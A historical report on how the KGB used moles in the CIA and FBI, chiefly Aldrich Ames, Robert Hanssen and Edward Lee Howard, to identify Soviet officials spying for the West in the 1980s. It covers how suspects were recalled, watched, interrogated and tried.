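# How the KGB caught Western spies by penetrating Western intelligence services

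## Soviet spies for the West and the two ways of finding them

During the Cold War, some Soviet officials secretly passed information to the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The KGB, the main Soviet security service from 1954 to 1991, caught many of them. In many of the best-documented cases, someone inside the CIA or the FBI had given their names to Moscow, usually for money. The Soviet state was notorious for watching its own officials and foreigners in the country, but this surveillance was not what exposed the spies in those cases.

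The "Western spies" in this history are mostly Soviet citizens who served as agents, meaning that they secretly gave information to a foreign intelligence service. An agent's contact is a case officer, an employee of that service who recruits and runs agents. A mole is an employee of one intelligence service who secretly works for the opposing one. A service has achieved a penetration when it has a mole or a hidden listening point inside its opponent. Counterintelligence is the work of finding, stopping and misleading foreign spies.

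Four men appear throughout this report. Edward Lee Howard joined the CIA in 1981, trained for a post in Moscow, lost his job in 1983 and probably began meeting the KGB in January 1985. As a former employee, he was not strictly a mole, though the secrets he gave away came from inside the CIA. Aldrich Ames, a career CIA officer, volunteered to the KGB in April 1985 and spied for Moscow until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Robert Hanssen, who spent most of his FBI career in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three periods, 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. Dmitri Polyakov, an officer of Soviet military intelligence who rose to general, offered his services to the FBI in New York in 1961, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1988.

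Newspapers often call people like Ames double agents, as ThePrint did when it reported his death. Professionals use the term only for an agent who appears to work for one service while another controls him. Ames was a mole, and Polyakov, on the usual view, was simply an agent.

The heaviest losses came in 1985 and 1986, when the CIA and the FBI lost "nearly every significant human asset" then working against the Soviet Union, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the Department of Justice Inspector General's inquiry into the Hanssen case.

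### Who the agents were, and who knew their names

Many of the agents were officers of the KGB or military intelligence. They had secrets the West wanted and permission to live abroad, which was rarer in the Soviet Union. In Moscow an American could hardly get to know a Soviet official. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, puts the longest safe meeting with a source there at about four to seven minutes. They could talk at leisure in cities abroad, such as New York or New Delhi.

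The Soviet communities abroad also included many people worth recruiting. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Intelligence and Counterintelligence* gives an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of Soviet citizens posted to the United States were gathering intelligence, and more than half in some Third World countries. Their own security officers could not watch them closely, as Viktor Cherkashin, a retired KGB colonel who served in the United States until 1986, explains in Espionage History Archive's interview *KGB Foreign Counterintelligence* (2016). Until 1979 the Washington embassy had no housing compound, and nearly a hundred employees lived with their families all over the city. The security officer could not have all of them followed, so he looked for irregular conduct, such as a man coming to work drunk, fighting with his wife or going into town for no known reason.

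Polyakov's career follows this pattern. He approached the Americans during a second tour at the Soviet mission to the United Nations, and later met American case officers in the back alleys of Rangoon and on a riverbank in New Delhi, according to Elaine Shannon's *Death of The Perfect Spy* in Time. Other agents fit the pattern too. The FBI's affidavit charging Ames referred to at least ten Soviet agents he had betrayed. Five of them had held posts at Soviet offices in the United States, where the FBI had recruited them, according to Thomas Powers's *The Spy Plot Thickens* in The Moscow Times.

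One of the exceptions, Adolf Tolkachev, was among the most valuable agents the CIA ever had. He worked on radar at a Moscow research institute and belonged to no intelligence service. In January 1977 he walked up to the local CIA chief at a gas station that diplomats used, and he then supplied military research secrets for more than seven years, according to a history of the case by Royden, a former CIA officer.

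An agent recruited abroad eventually went home, where the KGB could reach him. The proof of his spying was in files in Washington or New York. A service that runs an agent has to keep records of meetings, payments, plans for the next contact, and the intelligence he supplies. Code names hide his identity from most people who read these records, but someone has to know who he is, if only to judge whether his reports can be true.

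At the CIA, that knowledge sat mainly in the Soviet and East European Division, or SE Division, which ran operations against the Soviet bloc. Access to a single case could be very narrow; Orleans mentions a 1990 Moscow operation for which the headquarters access list had five names. Certain jobs, however, required access to many cases. In September 1983 Ames became chief of the division's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he had to read the files to review whether agents were genuine and whether the KGB might have discovered them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the post put him in a position to gain access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world. Howard had learned of several Moscow cases because he was about to help run them.

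The FBI kept its own files on the Soviet officials it had recruited, and guarded them less well. While still assigned to a criminal squad in New York, Hanssen spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in a closed file room where nobody monitored him, and worked out who some of the bureau's best sources were. When the FBI learned in 1986 that Moscow had arrested the bureau's two most important agents in the KGB, it tried to list the employees who had known about them. Poor document controls made that impossible, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The number of people who could betray an agent was therefore small, perhaps dozens compared with many thousands of Soviet officials, but larger than the services realized.

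### The Soviet services

The KGB combined tasks that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. Its First Chief Directorate collected intelligence abroad and ran moles there. Within it, Directorate K was responsible for protecting the First Chief Directorate's staff from recruitment and for penetrating hostile services. Officers of this branch, which KGB staff called Line KR, worked in Soviet embassies under diplomatic cover. One of them, Cherkashin, handled both Ames and Hanssen.

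The KGB's Second Chief Directorate handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union. Its First Department worked against Americans in Moscow, and a separate department, where Cherkashin spent seven years before moving to foreign work, dealt with the British. The directorate watched CIA officers and investigated Soviet citizens it suspected of helping them. Among the KGB's other branches, one followed people in the street, another tapped telephones and bugged rooms, and the Third Chief Directorate watched the armed forces. These activities, along with informers, mail checks and travel controls, made up the internal surveillance for which the country was known.

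The GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, was separate from the KGB and ran its own agents abroad. Hanssen sold his first secrets to the GRU in 1979, then chose the KGB in 1985 because he thought it was more professional and paid better. He approached the GRU again in 1993, and told investigators that he did so partly to ask why it was still running double agent cases he had exposed to the KGB years before. If his account is right, the two services did not necessarily share the information they bought.

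Information passed more smoothly between the KGB's two directorates, at least in the mid-1980s. Ames usually passed his papers over lunch to Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who acted as go-between for the KGB officers at the Washington embassy. The names reached the First Chief Directorate in Moscow, which could recall a suspect from a foreign post but relied on its domestic counterpart, the Second Chief Directorate, for most of the detective work at home. The Second Chief Directorate's First Department then took over and made the arrests in Moscow. Its chief in those years, Rem Krassilnikov, was in charge of investigating and arresting the people whom Ames, Hanssen and others had betrayed, according to The Moscow Times' obituary, *Krassilnikov, Bane of The CIA, Dead at 76*.

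### From conduct or from the files

A counterintelligence service can look for a spy at home or inside the foreign intelligence service he works for. At home, investigators watch the people who might be spying and the foreigners who might be receiving the secrets. They look for anything out of place, such as a diplomat who takes strange detours or an official with money he cannot explain, and try to narrow the field to one suspect by combining many such observations.

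Spies are hard to identify by their conduct because they are rare and odd behaviour is common. Suppose that 10,000 officials have access to secrets and ten of them are spies. Even a very good check on conduct, one that picks out eight of the ten spies and wrongly picks out only one innocent official in fifty, would leave investigators with eight spies and about 200 innocent people, each of whom would need months of further work. A careful agent also gives the watchers little to see. He leaves his material at a hidden spot, known as a dead drop, and his case officer collects it later, so the two need never meet.

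The other way is to start from the opposing service's records. Someone who can read the CIA's files on its Soviet agents does not need to sift through 10,000 people. The files may contain a name, or only a description that investigators then have to match to a person. The clearest example of such matching comes from the American side. In August 1985 the KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko defected and told the CIA that he had seen cables about a former CIA employee whom the KGB called "Robert". He did not know the man's real name, but few people fitted the description, and the CIA soon concluded that "Robert" was Howard.

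A mole is the obvious way into an opponent's records, but a bug or a broken cipher can also give access. When the CIA began to ask, late in 1985, why its agents were disappearing, it considered several explanations, according to the CIA Inspector General: mistakes by the agents or their case officers, a physical or electronic intrusion into its Moscow office or its communications, and a mole. All but the first meant that the KGB was reading American secrets directly, rather than finding the agents through surveillance in Moscow.

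The KGB's leaders preferred to find spies by penetrating Western services. A report of a January 1984 meeting of senior KGB officials, which Powers quotes, calls "agent penetration of the other side's intelligence and counterintelligence agencies" the chief means of keeping intelligence operations secure. When the KGB gave Ames a list of questions in 1989 for his return to Washington, the first item was information about Soviets spying for the CIA and other American services.

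Cherkashin goes further and states as a rule that "an agent is only exposed by another agent". He says that over several decades Soviet counterintelligence found just one spy through errors in the way the espionage was organised. That was Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel who met the wife of a British embassy employee in public places in broad daylight. Cherkashin's claim deserves some caution because he made his name running moles, and the rule makes that work look more important. But he had also worked for seven years in the domestic directorate, whose work the rule makes look less effective.

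### The lead and its confirmation

The KGB seldom relied on one method throughout a case. Ames could tell it that a certain man worked for the CIA, but according to Cherkashin he supplied no evidence for charging him. The KGB had to gather that itself, which Cherkashin calls "hellish labor". A man's presence in the CIA's files also did not prove that he was a traitor. The first Soviet volunteers Ames identified, in April 1985, were people the CIA already believed to be under KGB control. The KGB therefore usually began surveillance after a mole gave it a name, and a case that ended in court could look like the work of the surveillance teams alone.

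Observation could also come first, with information from the other side confirming the suspicion later. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, defected to the United States in 1978. KGB officers in New York had already noticed that something was wrong with him and that American intelligence was taking an interest, but they had no proof. According to Cherkashin, the First Chief Directorate had to wait until 1985, seven years after the defection, for reliable documents showing that Shevchenko had been working for the Americans.

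Moles and surveillance often both helped catch the same spy, so it is more useful to ask which supplied the lead, meaning the first information that directed investigators to a particular person or small group. Whatever later tested or proved the suspicion is confirmation. A second mole can also provide confirmation, as when Hanssen, in October 1985, named two KGB officers whom Ames had already named in June.

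Dates can sometimes help show how the KGB found a spy. On 13 June 1985, the day Ames handed over his main list in Washington, the KGB broke up a planned meeting in Moscow between a CIA officer and one of the agents on that list. Ames's list is therefore very unlikely to have provided the lead, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports the presumption that Howard did. Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* describes other cases, in which no known mole satisfactorily explains the agents' betrayal. Most KGB archives remain closed.

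For many of the Soviet officials who spied for the West, and for most of the important agents lost in 1985–86, the KGB's lead came from a mole in an American service or from Howard, a former employee of one. Surveillance at home served mainly to confirm the lead. This claim covers only agents whom the KGB caught; close surveillance may have deterred other people from spying or kept them from meeting a case officer at all. Evidence against the claim would be a run of cases in which a surveillance team, a hidden microphone or an informer first drew the KGB's attention to an official, and his name turned up in a mole's papers only later.

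## How moles in the CIA and FBI gave Moscow the names

Moscow was catching traitors this way before the KGB had that name. In the late summer of 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as vice-consul in Istanbul, secretly offered to defect to Britain. In return for money and asylum he promised to identify Soviet agents in British government offices, including one who ran a counterintelligence section in London. The offer reached Kim Philby, who headed the MI6 section that worked against Soviet espionage. Philby had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s and had good reason to think that Volkov meant him. He told his Soviet contact, arranged to handle the case himself and delayed his trip to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, Soviet officers had taken Volkov to Moscow, where the authorities executed him.

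Volkov's offer reached Philby because of the job he held, and Philby reported it to Moscow to save himself. Forty years later, Aldrich Ames gained the same kind of knowledge through his job at the CIA, and he also had reason to use it to protect himself.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames learned the names as a counterintelligence branch chief, and a side assignment gave him a way to pass them on. In March 1984 he began helping a CIA field office that looked for possible recruits among Soviet officials in Washington. He used a false name and posed as an expert on the Soviet Union from an interagency intelligence staff. He met one embassy official for almost a year. When that official went home, he suggested that Ames continue with Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist.

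The field office, the FBI and Ames's immediate supervisor all allowed him to have lunch with Soviet diplomats, even though he knew the names of the CIA's agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, senior managers in the SE Division later said they had not known of the meetings and would have forbidden them.

By the winter of 1984–85 Ames was short of money. As part of the separation from his first wife, he had taken on $33,350 of debts and agreed to pay her another $12,600. He was now living with Rosario Casas, a Colombian woman he planned to marry. He later conceded that his position had not been desperate. He planned what he called "a scam to get money from the KGB", selling Moscow information he considered worthless.

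On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and handed the duty officer an envelope addressed to the senior KGB officer there. Inside was a note about the two or three Soviet volunteers whom the CIA already believed to be working for the KGB. The KGB could check the note against its own records, so it was good proof that the writer had seen CIA files. Ames also enclosed a page from the SE Division's internal directory with his name highlighted, and asked for $50,000. On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy passed him a note agreeing to the price and proposing Chuvakhin as go-between. Two days later Chuvakhin gave him the cash.

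Ames said he had considered the business finished at that point. Less than four weeks later, on 13 June, he wrapped five to seven pounds of CIA message traffic in plastic bags, carried them out of headquarters and gave them to Chuvakhin. The papers identified at least ten or so of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. CIA officials testified that they knew of no single meeting at which the KGB had received more sensitive material. Ames said the KGB had not asked for these names or promised him more money.

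Ames gave more than one explanation for exposing the agents. He told the committee's chairman that he had gone through those weeks as if sleepwalking, though convinced that he could now have as much money as he could ever use. He also admitted that he exposed them partly to protect himself, and the CIA Inspector General gives the same motive for the June delivery. Some of the CIA's best agents were KGB officers, and any of them might have heard of a new source in Washington and warned the Americans. Self-protection explains his betrayal of the KGB officers better than his betrayal of the Soviet military officers, who were less likely to learn about a KGB source.

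Ames continued to give the KGB the identities of agents, details of double agent operations and descriptions of how the CIA worked. The FBI later identified more than 14 meetings between him and Chuvakhin from May 1985 to July 1986. Chuvakhin usually brought $20,000 to $50,000 in cash. In August and September 1985 Ames was one of three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, the defector whose information exposed Howard, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. That autumn the KGB told Ames that it would pay him another $2 million and hold it for him, a promise that he said "sealed his cooperation".

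From July 1986 to July 1989 Ames served in Rome as a branch chief, with access to agents' true identities and the details of planned meetings. He took documents out of the office in shopping bags. He could meet his Soviet contact, a diplomat, openly because his colleagues believed he was trying to recruit the man. Three times the diplomat drove Ames, crouched in the car with a hat over his face, into a Soviet compound for long talks with an officer from Moscow. By the end of this posting the KGB had paid him about $1.8 million and set aside $900,000 more for him.

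Back in Washington he switched to dead drops, which held much less paper than a shopping bag. He sat on a promotion panel that gave him the names and personnel records of all the CIA's operations officers at one middle grade, and then spent almost a year in the Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on American double agent operations. In December 1991 he moved to counternarcotics work, which was less useful to Moscow. In 1992 he wrote to his handlers, "My lack of access frustrates me."

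Ames acknowledged giving Moscow information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases and said he could not remember what else he had passed. He admitted receiving $2.5 million. He died in a Maryland prison in January 2026, aged 84, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies*.

### Robert Hanssen

Ames put his name in the first envelope. Hanssen never gave his to the officers who handled him.

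Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and moved to Soviet counterintelligence in New York in March 1979. He had already read through espionage files he had no need to see. His new office put him in charge of its counterintelligence database, so he handled much of what it learned. In November 1979, while on duty, he took a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. Over the next year and a half he gave the GRU a list of known and suspected Soviet intelligence officers and exposed Dmitri Polyakov, who he feared might be a threat to him. The GRU paid him at least $21,000. Hanssen stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife found him reading a GRU message in the basement.

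He learned far more in his next jobs, at FBI headquarters. He worked first in the Budget Unit, which needed sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division to write the bureau's funding requests to Congress. From 1983 he worked in the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he gained access to the FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union.

In October 1985, nine days after starting a new post in New York, Hanssen wrote to a senior KGB officer. He promised a box of highly secret documents and asked for $100,000, of which the KGB paid half. He also warned of "certain risks to my security" and named three KGB officers whom American intelligence had recruited, Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had already named Motorin and Martynov in June. Hanssen's letter appears in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission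 for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which the attorney general appointed after Hanssen's arrest.

Hanssen signed himself "Ramon" or "Ramon Garcia" and exchanged papers for money at dead drops, so no KGB officer needed to see his face. This protected him from KGB officers working for the Americans, such as Motorin and Martynov, who might report that Moscow had a good source in Washington but could not say who it was. Hanssen later became less careful. He gave the KGB FBI inspection reports and wiretap applications that plainly came from inside the bureau, and suggested that it try to recruit his closest friend, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

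In 1987 he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit, a post he found "overwhelmingly attractive" because of its broad access. By the end of 1991 he had delivered thousands of pages and dozens of computer disks. They contained the identities of past and current agents in the Soviet services, the whereabouts of KGB defectors in the United States and a complete compendium of double agent operations. The KGB gave him three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash. He broke off contact that December, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for moles.

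When Hanssen approached the Russians again in 1999, he was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where he had perhaps a few hours of real work a day. He still had a desktop computer connected to the FBI's Automated Case Support system, which held the bureau's internal case documents. He used it to get information about two FBI sources in the Russian intelligence services, as well as the names of several people the FBI suspected of espionage. The Russians paid him $50,000 and had left another $50,000 for him by the time the FBI arrested him in February 2001.

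Over his career as a spy he received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. His handlers said they had deposited about $800,000 more for him in a Moscow bank. He died in prison in 2023.

### Edward Lee Howard

While Howard was training for a post in Moscow, the CIA gave him details of several operations there, including information that identified the agents. In 1983, before he could take up the post, he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. The CIA abruptly dismissed him, but he still remembered the details of the operations.

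He grew more bitter over the following year and decided late in 1984 to take revenge by betraying CIA operations. The CIA believes he met the KGB in January and May 1985, so he probably gave his information before Ames delivered the large package of documents in June.

The evidence about what Howard said is thinner than the evidence about Ames and Hanssen, who pleaded guilty and answered investigators' questions at length. Howard slipped away from FBI surveillance in September 1985, two days after agents confronted him, and settled in the Soviet Union. He maintained his innocence until his death in Russia in 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence writes that he "presumably" disclosed several operations. Investigators had to infer his part from what he had known, what Yurchenko reported and which operations failed.

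### What the cases had in common

Ames, Hanssen and Howard all volunteered. Ames and Hanssen already worked for the CIA and FBI when they approached Moscow, and Howard had lost his job. Philby, by contrast, had joined the Soviet side as a young man, out of communist conviction, and then worked his way into British intelligence over several years. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs cites research on 117 Americans whom the government prosecuted for espionage between 1945 and 1990, or whose guilt was clear. Most had volunteered, and money was the most common motive. The number of known cases doubled between the 1950s and the 1970s and doubled again in the 1980s.

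The KGB's success owed a good deal to luck. Its leaders gave priority to penetrating Western services, but its best American sources volunteered, by walking in or writing letters. The KGB contributed by taking them seriously, paying them and looking after them. It paid Ames a month after he delivered the envelope. Russian intelligence did not always welcome volunteers. When Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage in 1993, the officer refused his package, and the Russian government protested to Washington, apparently believing that the FBI had sent him.

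Fear of exposure also gave moles a reason to volunteer names. A Western agent inside the KGB or GRU was the person most likely to unmask an American working for Moscow. Philby had faced the same danger from Volkov. Ames and Hanssen both admitted betraying agents partly for this reason, and when Hanssen warned Moscow about risks to his security, he named three agents. Howard apparently acted out of revenge, and he had no comparable need to remove people who might identify him.

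The harm each man could do depended more on his duties than on his rank. Ames was a mid-ranking officer with a poor record in the field. Hanssen was a weak manager who liked computers and administrative work. Both held jobs, such as reviewing agents' security, running a database or preparing a budget, that gave them access to information on many cases. Ames could therefore expose ten or more agents with one bundle of papers.

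Any volunteer could still be a dangle, someone an intelligence service sends for its opponent to recruit, and a false list of traitors could have led the KGB to arrest its own loyal officers. A second source made such a deception less likely. Ames at the CIA and Hanssen at the FBI approached the KGB separately, and both named Motorin and Martynov. If those two had belonged to a group of forty KGB officers, someone inventing accusations by picking two of the forty at random would have had a 1 in 780 chance of choosing the same pair.

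When Ames and Hanssen gave the KGB the same name, it was very unlikely that either man had made a mistake or invented it, although the CIA and FBI could still have planned a deception together. Cherkashin, who handled both cases, was well placed to compare them. The commission calls Ames and Hanssen "important dual sources" for many pieces of intelligence, above all the identities of Soviet officers working for the Americans. Ames and Howard also both gave the KGB information about at least one of the same agents in Moscow.

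### The controls that failed

Official inquiries found that the CIA and FBI had rules that might have limited the damage, but that employees often ignored them or managers dropped them. After an arrest, investigators can easily overrate warning signs. Ames's heavy drinking, for instance, did not stand out in a directorate where some colleagues drank more, and the CIA Inspector General concluded that alcohol abuse cannot by itself indicate espionage. But several failures involved specific decisions about access.

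One of these came two months before Ames took his envelope to the Soviet embassy. His plan to marry a foreign citizen, Rosario, had prompted a background check on her. She passed, but in February 1985 the CIA's counterintelligence staff still recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job. The head of the operations directorate accepted the recommendation, but nobody carried it out.

Officials also failed to enforce the rules on meeting foreigners. Ames had to write a report after every contact with Chuvakhin, but by July 1985 he had stopped. The FBI knew that the lunches were continuing and asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times, but neither agency pressed the matter. Ames said he had deliberately avoided complete reports because he thought officials would notice contradictions in them, or see that the meetings were producing nothing, and end the operation that gave him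 his excuse for seeing the Soviets.

The CIA also did not check what its employees carried home. It had introduced random searches at its exits in the late 1970s but abandoned them because they inconvenienced staff. Many of the papers Ames took were untracked copies. His KGB handlers told him they were amazed at how much he could remove without arousing suspicion.

The FBI's main weakness was its failure to enforce the need-to-know rule, under which employees should see only the secrets their work requires. Every FBI employee had a Top Secret clearance, so clearance alone did not limit who could see a file. The bureau had grown up around criminal investigations, which agents solve by sharing information, and many agents saw restrictions as a nuisance. Hanssen walked into meetings uninvited and picked up secrets at lunch with colleagues. Before his failed approach to the GRU in 1993, he returned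 to his former section and used a system he had helped to build to produce a summary of the section's double agent cases.

Computers made such browsing easier. Hanssen told the commission's staff that "any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system". He made thousands of searches in the Automated Case Support system for information he had no reason to see. He also looked up his own name, his address and the places where he left packages, to find out whether the FBI suspected him. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI did not examine those records unless someone had made an accusation. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating.

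The FBI paid equally little attention to Hanssen's finances. He put thousands of dollars from the KGB into a savings account under his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 25 years the bureau never asked him to complete a detailed financial disclosure form, which he said would have deterred him most.

The CIA told Howard the identities of agents in Moscow before it had finished deciding whether he was fit to go there. Dismissing him ended his access to new secrets, but it also gave him a grievance, and he could still sell the secrets he knew. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the affair in 1986, found that senior officers had continued to overlook signs that he was dangerous. It blamed this partly on the SE Division's inability to imagine a colleague working for the other side.

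Better searches and stricter accounting for documents would have reduced the volume of secrets reaching Moscow, but they would have done less to protect agents, because a mole can remember a name. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs concedes that its proposed document controls would not stop a disloyal employee from memorising what he read. Protecting an agent's identity therefore depends mainly on limiting how many people learn it.

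In January 1986, the SE Division sharply reduced the number of employees who could learn about new cases. New agents then appeared to survive. But the losses might have slowed without the new rules, because Ames had left for language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome in July 1986.

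## From a name to an arrest

When the CIA restricted access to its new cases in January 1986, the KGB had already held Ames's main list for seven months, and several of the men on it were in prison. Before imprisoning a man on the list, the KGB had to check the name, bring him home without alarming him if he was abroad, and then find its own evidence. Some suspects were living in foreign capitals, where they could reach an American officer with one telephone call.

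### Checking the name

Ames and Hanssen had both identified Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin as FBI recruits, so a mistake was unlikely, but the KGB had little evidence beyond what Ames and Hanssen had said. In a letter that reached the KGB's Washington officers on about 8 November 1985, Hanssen wrote that he had seen videotapes of the recruited officers' debriefings but could not send papers about them without drawing suspicion to himself. To help the KGB find evidence, he added that the FBI had paid the men more than they could have skimmed from money meant for their own agents, and that one of them took his cash home on leave in a bag with banknotes sewn into the base.

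Investigators could follow up hints like these without revealing, or even knowing, where the hints came from. Once an officer was in Moscow, they could inspect his savings, luggage and purchases.

Even a good source did not always lead to a quick arrest. Hanssen's first letter, in October 1985, also named Boris Yuzhin, a KGB officer who had worked in San Francisco under cover as a student and later as a correspondent for the Soviet news agency TASS. Yuzhin's posting ended in 1982, and the KGB investigated him after he came home. It did not arrest him until December 1986, more than a year after Hanssen's letter. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, and an amnesty freed him in 1992.

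### Bringing the suspect home

The KGB could not arrest an officer in Athens or Washington, and if he sensed danger there, he could defect within hours. It needed to give him a believable reason to travel.

Colonel Sergei Bokhan was deputy chief of the GRU station in Athens and had worked for the CIA for ten years. On 21 May 1985 his chief gave him a cable. According to the cable, Bokhan's 18-year-old son Alex was having trouble at his military school in Kiev, and Bokhan should take his holiday three months early and go home. But a few days earlier, Bokhan's brother-in-law in Kiev had told him by phone that Alex was doing well. Bokhan told Smithsonian Magazine that he knew at once the cable was a trick.

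Bokhan called an emergency number at the American embassy and asked for a Greek employee who did not exist. The person who answered said he had the wrong number, and this exchange set up a meeting with his case officer that night. A few days later he told his wife and daughter that he was going for a jog. He drove around Athens for almost an hour to check that nobody was following him, walked through a pedestrian tunnel under a highway and got into his case officer's car at the other end. A CIA plane took him out of Greece.

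The KGB lured Leonid Poleshchuk home with the chance to buy a flat for his son. Poleshchuk was the deputy chief for counterintelligence at the KGB's station in Lagos, and the CIA had recruited him years earlier in Nepal. His son Andrei, a 23-year-old journalist, still lived in his parents' Moscow flat and wanted his own, but flats were nearly impossible to find even for a KGB family. The KGB arranged for a friend and former colleague of Poleshchuk's wife to hear of one the family could buy, and in the spring of 1985 the friend wrote to her in Lagos about it. Poleshchuk took his holiday early to close the deal.

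He asked the CIA for $20,000 to pay for the flat. The CIA thought carrying that much cash through the airport was too risky for him, so it promised to leave the money in Moscow inside a false rock. The KGB arrested him at the beginning of August, about two weeks after he got home. The KGB had both this pretext and the cable to Bokhan under way in May, before Ames delivered his list, so it may have got its lead from somebody else.

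Martynov was harder to bring home. He was a KGB lieutenant colonel who collected scientific and technical secrets in Washington, and he had worked for the Americans since 1982. Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, spent months looking for a way to get him home without alarming him or the FBI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How KGB Kept Ames' Role Secret* (1997). He found none until early November, when Yurchenko, the KGB officer who had defected in August, walked out on his CIA escorts at a Washington restaurant and returned to the Soviet embassy, saying that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him.

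Cherkashin did not believe any of this, but he embraced Yurchenko and staged two press conferences for him. After such a scandal, Yurchenko needed an escort for the flight home, and the KGB told Martynov to join it. Senior CIA officials watching the departure on television saw Martynov board the plane. "I don't like the looks of this," said Paul Redmond, one of the CIA's Soviet experts. The KGB arrested Martynov when he landed, on 7 November 1985.

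Martynov had told his wife Natalia and their two children that he would soon be back. Ten days later she received a note from him asking her to bring the children to Moscow, according to Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames*, an extract from a book on the case. He was already in custody, so the KGB must have arranged or at least allowed the note. As soon as their plane landed, she understood that he was in trouble.

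Motorin, a KGB major, finished his posting in Washington around the turn of 1984–85, months before either Ames or Hanssen approached the KGB in 1985. The KGB therefore had no need to lure him home, though some later accounts say it lured him as well. He was living in Moscow when Ames named him in June, yet the KGB waited until November or December to arrest him. It may have waited because of Martynov, who had served at the same embassy and could have heard of the arrest while he was still in Washington and free to defect.

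The three pretexts differed in how easily the target could check them. Bokhan could ask his own family, and by chance he had just done so. Poleshchuk heard about the flat from a friend of his wife's, who had no apparent reason to deceive him, and it was hard to find out from Lagos whether the flat was for sale. Martynov's errand was genuine, since Yurchenko was flying home in front of the world's press. Bokhan's cable was also more alarming than Poleshchuk's good news about a flat, because it called him back to face trouble, which an officer with a secret was bound to find ominous.

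### Searching, watching and waiting

Once a suspect was in Moscow, the KGB could enter his home and follow him wherever he went, which it could hardly attempt abroad. Soviet internal surveillance teams would have struggled to pick out one spy among thousands of officials, but now they had a single man to watch and knew what they were looking for.

The KGB could still fail to get a confession. Oleg Gordievsky, newly promoted to head its London station, had secretly worked for MI6 for 11 years when Moscow recalled him in May 1985. He found his flat door secured with a lock he never used because he had lost the key, and concluded that the KGB had searched the place. At a KGB country house, his hosts gave him drugged brandy. When he woke, a general told him that he had already confessed and should do it again. He did not confess. His superiors told him they knew he had been deceiving them for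 years, but they moved him to a harmless job and left him free.

Gordievsky believed that the KGB lacked the evidence to arrest him and was waiting for him to contact the British. This is his own interpretation, but the KGB's conduct is hard to explain otherwise. The delay gave him time to signal MI6, slip out of Moscow and cross the Finnish border hidden in a British car. A tribunal later sentenced him to death in his absence.

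The watchers most wanted to catch a suspect collecting a package or meeting a case officer, because either act was difficult to explain away. Catching Poleshchuk with the false rock could have given them such evidence. A Russian television documentary shows a shadowy figure picking it up, but Poleshchuk's son, Andrei, told Smithsonian Magazine that the figure was an actor and that his father never reached the rock. Andrei was not present, so his account is not conclusive, but the film is also weak evidence if the scene was a reconstruction.

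### Interrogation and trial

Andrei came home from work at two in the morning on 3 August 1985 and saw strangers through the windows. KGB men searched the flat until daylight, then drove him, his mother and his grandmother in separate cars to Lefortovo, the KGB's prison in Moscow. They questioned him for months. When he finally refused to answer unless they told him whom his father had worked for, they showed him a note in his father's handwriting with the words "I met Joe". An American whom Poleshchuk knew as Joe had recruited him in Nepal.

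By that stage the KGB had a written admission, but how it got one is uncertain. Andrei saw his father only once more, after the sentence, and found him so thin and pale that he sensed the KGB had tortured him. The KGB also held Andrei's mother in a sanatorium, where it drugged and questioned her. After Bokhan escaped, the KGB took his wife back to Moscow, where she went to Lefortovo two or three times a week for two years. Questioning relatives could turn up corroboration, and a prisoner would have known that the KGB could reach his family.

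Part of the evidence against Motorin was unexplained dollars, which a prosecutor could present without mentioning an American mole. The court heard that he had received $20,000 from the FBI, and it cited his purchase of a water bed as proof of Western decadence. The FBI had paid him $100 and later $200 at each meeting, and set aside another $500 each time in case he defected. At $200 a meeting, he would have needed a hundred meetings in about two years to collect $20,000. The court's figure may have been too high, or it may have included money he never received.

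Viktor Chebrikov, the KGB's chairman, explained the penalties for espionage to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, on 25 September 1986. He called espionage the most dangerous state crime and said it carried execution or 15 years, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive (2016). The Military Collegium of the Soviet Supreme Court, which sat in closed session, sentenced Martynov to death, according to the Iofe Foundation's *Martynov Valery*.

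The time between arrest and execution varied. Poleshchuk was tried in June 1986 and executed on 30 July, almost a year after his arrest. Motorin was tried in October and November 1986 and executed in February 1987. Martynov was shot on 28 May 1987, more than 18 months after his flight home. The long intervals suggest that the KGB did much of its work on a case after the arrest. They also gave it many months to learn from the prisoner what he had told the Americans.

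### Dmitri Polyakov

Polyakov's case took longer than any of these. Hanssen gave his name to the GRU in 1979, and the KGB arrested him in 1986.

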